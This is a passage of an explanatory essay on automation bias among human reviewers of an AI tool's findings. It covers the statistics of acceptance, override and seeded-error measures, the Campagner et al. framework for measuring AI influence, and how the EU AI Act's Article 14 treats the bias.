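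There is still reason to have someone sign. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can weaken users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability, and removing the reviewer's name could make this worse. The reviewer could instead mark each finding on the sign-off as "checked against the evidence", "accepted on the tool's record" or "not examined". The manager who approved the schedule would sign for the last two groups, which would also give managers a reason to ask how good the tool's record is.

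Fear of blame might make reviewers more cautious without making them more discerning. Skitka gave people a scenario in which an automated system and the gauges at a nuclear plant disagreed about whether to shut down the reactor. People were more inclined to shut it down when failing to do so could release radioactivity, regardless of the reliability of the source recommending shutdown. This is a reasonable response to danger, but a reviewer who responded similarly to every finding she signed for would ask many needless questions.

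### What the common measures show

Managers can't watch a reviewer think, so they have to rely on traces of her work.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | A sudden change in the tool or its users | Whether the accepted findings were right |
| Override rate | How often reviewers reject the tool's findings | Whether they were right to reject them |
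| Reviewing time | That a review was too short to be real | Whether a longer one was careful |
| Documented disagreement | That someone reached a different view, and why | How many doubts nobody recorded |
| Seeded errors found | The share of known faults that reviewers catch | How they do with kinds of fault nobody seeded |

The acceptance rate is the easiest measure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. In the invented case, a perfect reviewer would accept the tool's 379 correct findings and reject its 21 wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 94.75 per cent. A reviewer who read nothing and rejected 20 findings at random to look thorough would have a rate of 95 per cent.

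| | Perfect reviewer | Careless reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Right findings accepted | 379 | 360 |
| Right findings rejected | 0 | 19 |
| Wrong findings rejected | 21 | 1 |
| Wrong findings accepted | 0 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

A mediocre reviewer with a worse tool could produce the same figure. If the tool were wrong about 40 findings and she caught half of them without rejecting any sound ones, she would also accept 380 of 400. In general, the acceptance rate is

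A = 1 - er - (1 - e)f

where e is the tool's error rate, r the share of its wrong findings that the reviewer rejects and f the share of its right findings that she rejects. A manager who knows only A has one equation with three unknowns. If he responded by requiring reviewers to override at least 5 per cent of findings, the careless reviewer would already meet the target.

Re-examining some of the accepted findings would tell the reviewers apart. A colleague who checked a random 60 of the careless reviewer's accepted findings would have about a 97 per cent chance of discovering at least one that was wrong. At half an hour each, this would take 30 hours. A similar check of the rejected findings would show how many of her objections were justified.

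Time records are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. A reviewer who accepts 40 findings in ten minutes can't have read the evidence for them, but one who takes two hours may have spent most of that time doing something else.

Disagreement is most informative when reviewers record a judgement before seeing the tool's. If the first hypothetical reviewer recorded only ten disagreements instead of the expected 58, her manager should find out why. She might be a better reviewer than he thought, or she might be seeing the tool's findings before she records her own.

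### How much a seeded-error score can prove

Seeded errors measure r directly, because the agency knows which findings are wrong. Suppose reviewers find 24 of 30. Their detection rate is 80 per cent, but another 30 errors of the same difficulty might give a different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.80 and n = 30, the midpoint is 0.766 and the margin is 0.139, so the interval runs from about 63 to 90 per cent. Reviewers who miss one error in ten and reviewers who miss more than one in three could both plausibly score 80 per cent.

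The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 - p)/n), gives 66 to 94 per cent, but it works badly for small samples and high scores. If reviewers found all 30 errors, it would give a margin of zero, wrongly implying that they could never miss one. The Wilson interval would run from 89 to 100 per cent.

The range matters when an agency uses the score to estimate how many errors remain undetected. If reviewers also found eight real errors in the tool's output, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply about ten in total, with two still undetected. Using the ends of the interval instead would put the number undetected anywhere from about one to about five. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, but the expert who writes a seeded error may well make it more obvious than a real one.

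Small samples are also a poor basis for judging individuals. If 20 reviewers each had a true detection rate of 80 per cent and each faced 30 seeded errors, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them would find 19 or fewer. That reviewer would look much worse than her colleagues and might be sent for retraining, even though the difference was due to chance.

Tracking changes over time is no easier. If the same group found 24 of 30 errors one year and 20 of 30 the next, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 35 percentage points to a rise of about nine. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall in the detection rate from 80 to 70 per cent, the agency would need roughly 290 seeded errors in each year. It could combine results from many reviewers to reach that number, but it would need somewhat more errors because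 those seen by the same person or in the same application are not fully independent.

Like any hit rate, a detection score also needs a false-alarm rate beside it.

### From agreement to influence

Agreement between a reviewer and a tool doesn't show whether the tool changed the reviewer's mind. In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues define an AI system's influence as the capacity of its output to change a user's decision or their opinion of that decision, including their confidence in it. They argue that agreement and switch rates are not enough, and propose measures that also account for whether each change was for the better.

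In an invented example, two reviewers each judge 400 requirements before seeing the tool's findings, and each disagrees with the tool on 60. The tool is right in 40 of those cases and the reviewer in 20. After seeing the findings, each reviewer switches to the tool's answer in 30 of the 60 cases.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly switched | 28 | 15 |
| Wrongly switched | 2 | 15 |
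| Rightly kept her answer | 18 | 5 |
| Wrongly kept her answer | 12 | 25 |
| Right answers before seeing the tool | 20 | 20 |
| Right answers afterwards | 46 | 20 |

Both reviewers end up agreeing with the tool on 370 of 400 requirements, and both have a switch rate of 50 per cent. But A got 26 more answers right with the tool than without it, while B got no more right.

One ratio in the framework divides the odds of wrongly switching by the odds of rightly keeping one's answer, with both odds taken over all decisions. It is (2/398) / (18/382), or 0.11, for A and (15/385) / (5/395), or 3.1, for B. A value above 1 means that the reviewer gave up correct answers more often than she defended them. Another ratio compares wrongly keeping an answer with rightly switching, and is 0.41 for A and 1.7 for B. B therefore tended both to give up correct answers and to keep wrong ones, which her switch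 rate does not show.

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, covering MRI scans, heart traces, X-rays and endoscopy. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81 per cent of cases, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied considerably and was highest for X-rays, with an index of 0.27. For MRI scans, clinicians showed substantial "self-anchoring", or attachment to their own first answers, with a value of 6.94, which limited how much the AI could help. A policy aimed only at reducing automation bias could have made the self-anchoring worse.

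A licensing agency could use these measures only if reviewers recorded a first judgement and somebody knew the right answer, which in practice limits the measures to seeded errors, re-examined findings and old applications with known faults. They also need careful interpretation, because a tool that rarely changes a good reviewer's mind could still be worth having if one of those changes stopped a dangerous design. Campagner and colleagues assume instead that an AI system is useless if users neither rely on it nor find it influential.

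### The European Union's duty of awareness

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), overseers must be enabled "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The Act doesn't govern the NRC, but it shows how a legislator has tried to turn research on the bias into a legal duty.

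Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that its duty of awareness doesn't match the bias's causes. The Act mentions automation bias only in the duties of the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, but the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, controls workload, training and staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the provision as a requirement to notify users that the bias exists.

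If that happened, much of the burden would fall on the reviewer. She would have read the notice, so an investigator could say she knew the risk, even if the screen hid the contrary evidence and her manager gave her a minute per finding. Awareness alone might not help her much, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about errors of omission and commission reduced only their errors of commission.

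Laux and Ruschemeier base their reply on the rest of the Act. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which they take to mean that providers must use measures that actually reduce automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these provisions could cover the design of the screen and the reviewer's schedule as well as her state of mind. This interpretation is reasonable, but they present part of it, the deployer's duty to enable awareness, only as plausible.

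Even on this reading, enforcement would be difficult, because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. An agency that kept reviewers' first judgements and their results on seeded errors would have much better evidence.

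They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The research conflicts on many points, so a provider could seldom determine from such a reference exactly what to build, but might still find it hard to defend using only a warning notice. They also want the standards to cover other biases, since a provider worried only about automation bias might encourage overseers to reject good advice.

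The Act also has a gap for tools meant only to support people. Providers can assess for themselves that certain systems are not high-risk, for example because a system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias can make such a system decisive anyway, yet Article 14 would not apply to it. EU data protection law gives more weight to a system's actual influence. In a credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated if the final outcome rests decisively on the machine's score, even where a person had the power to decide otherwise.

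The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.
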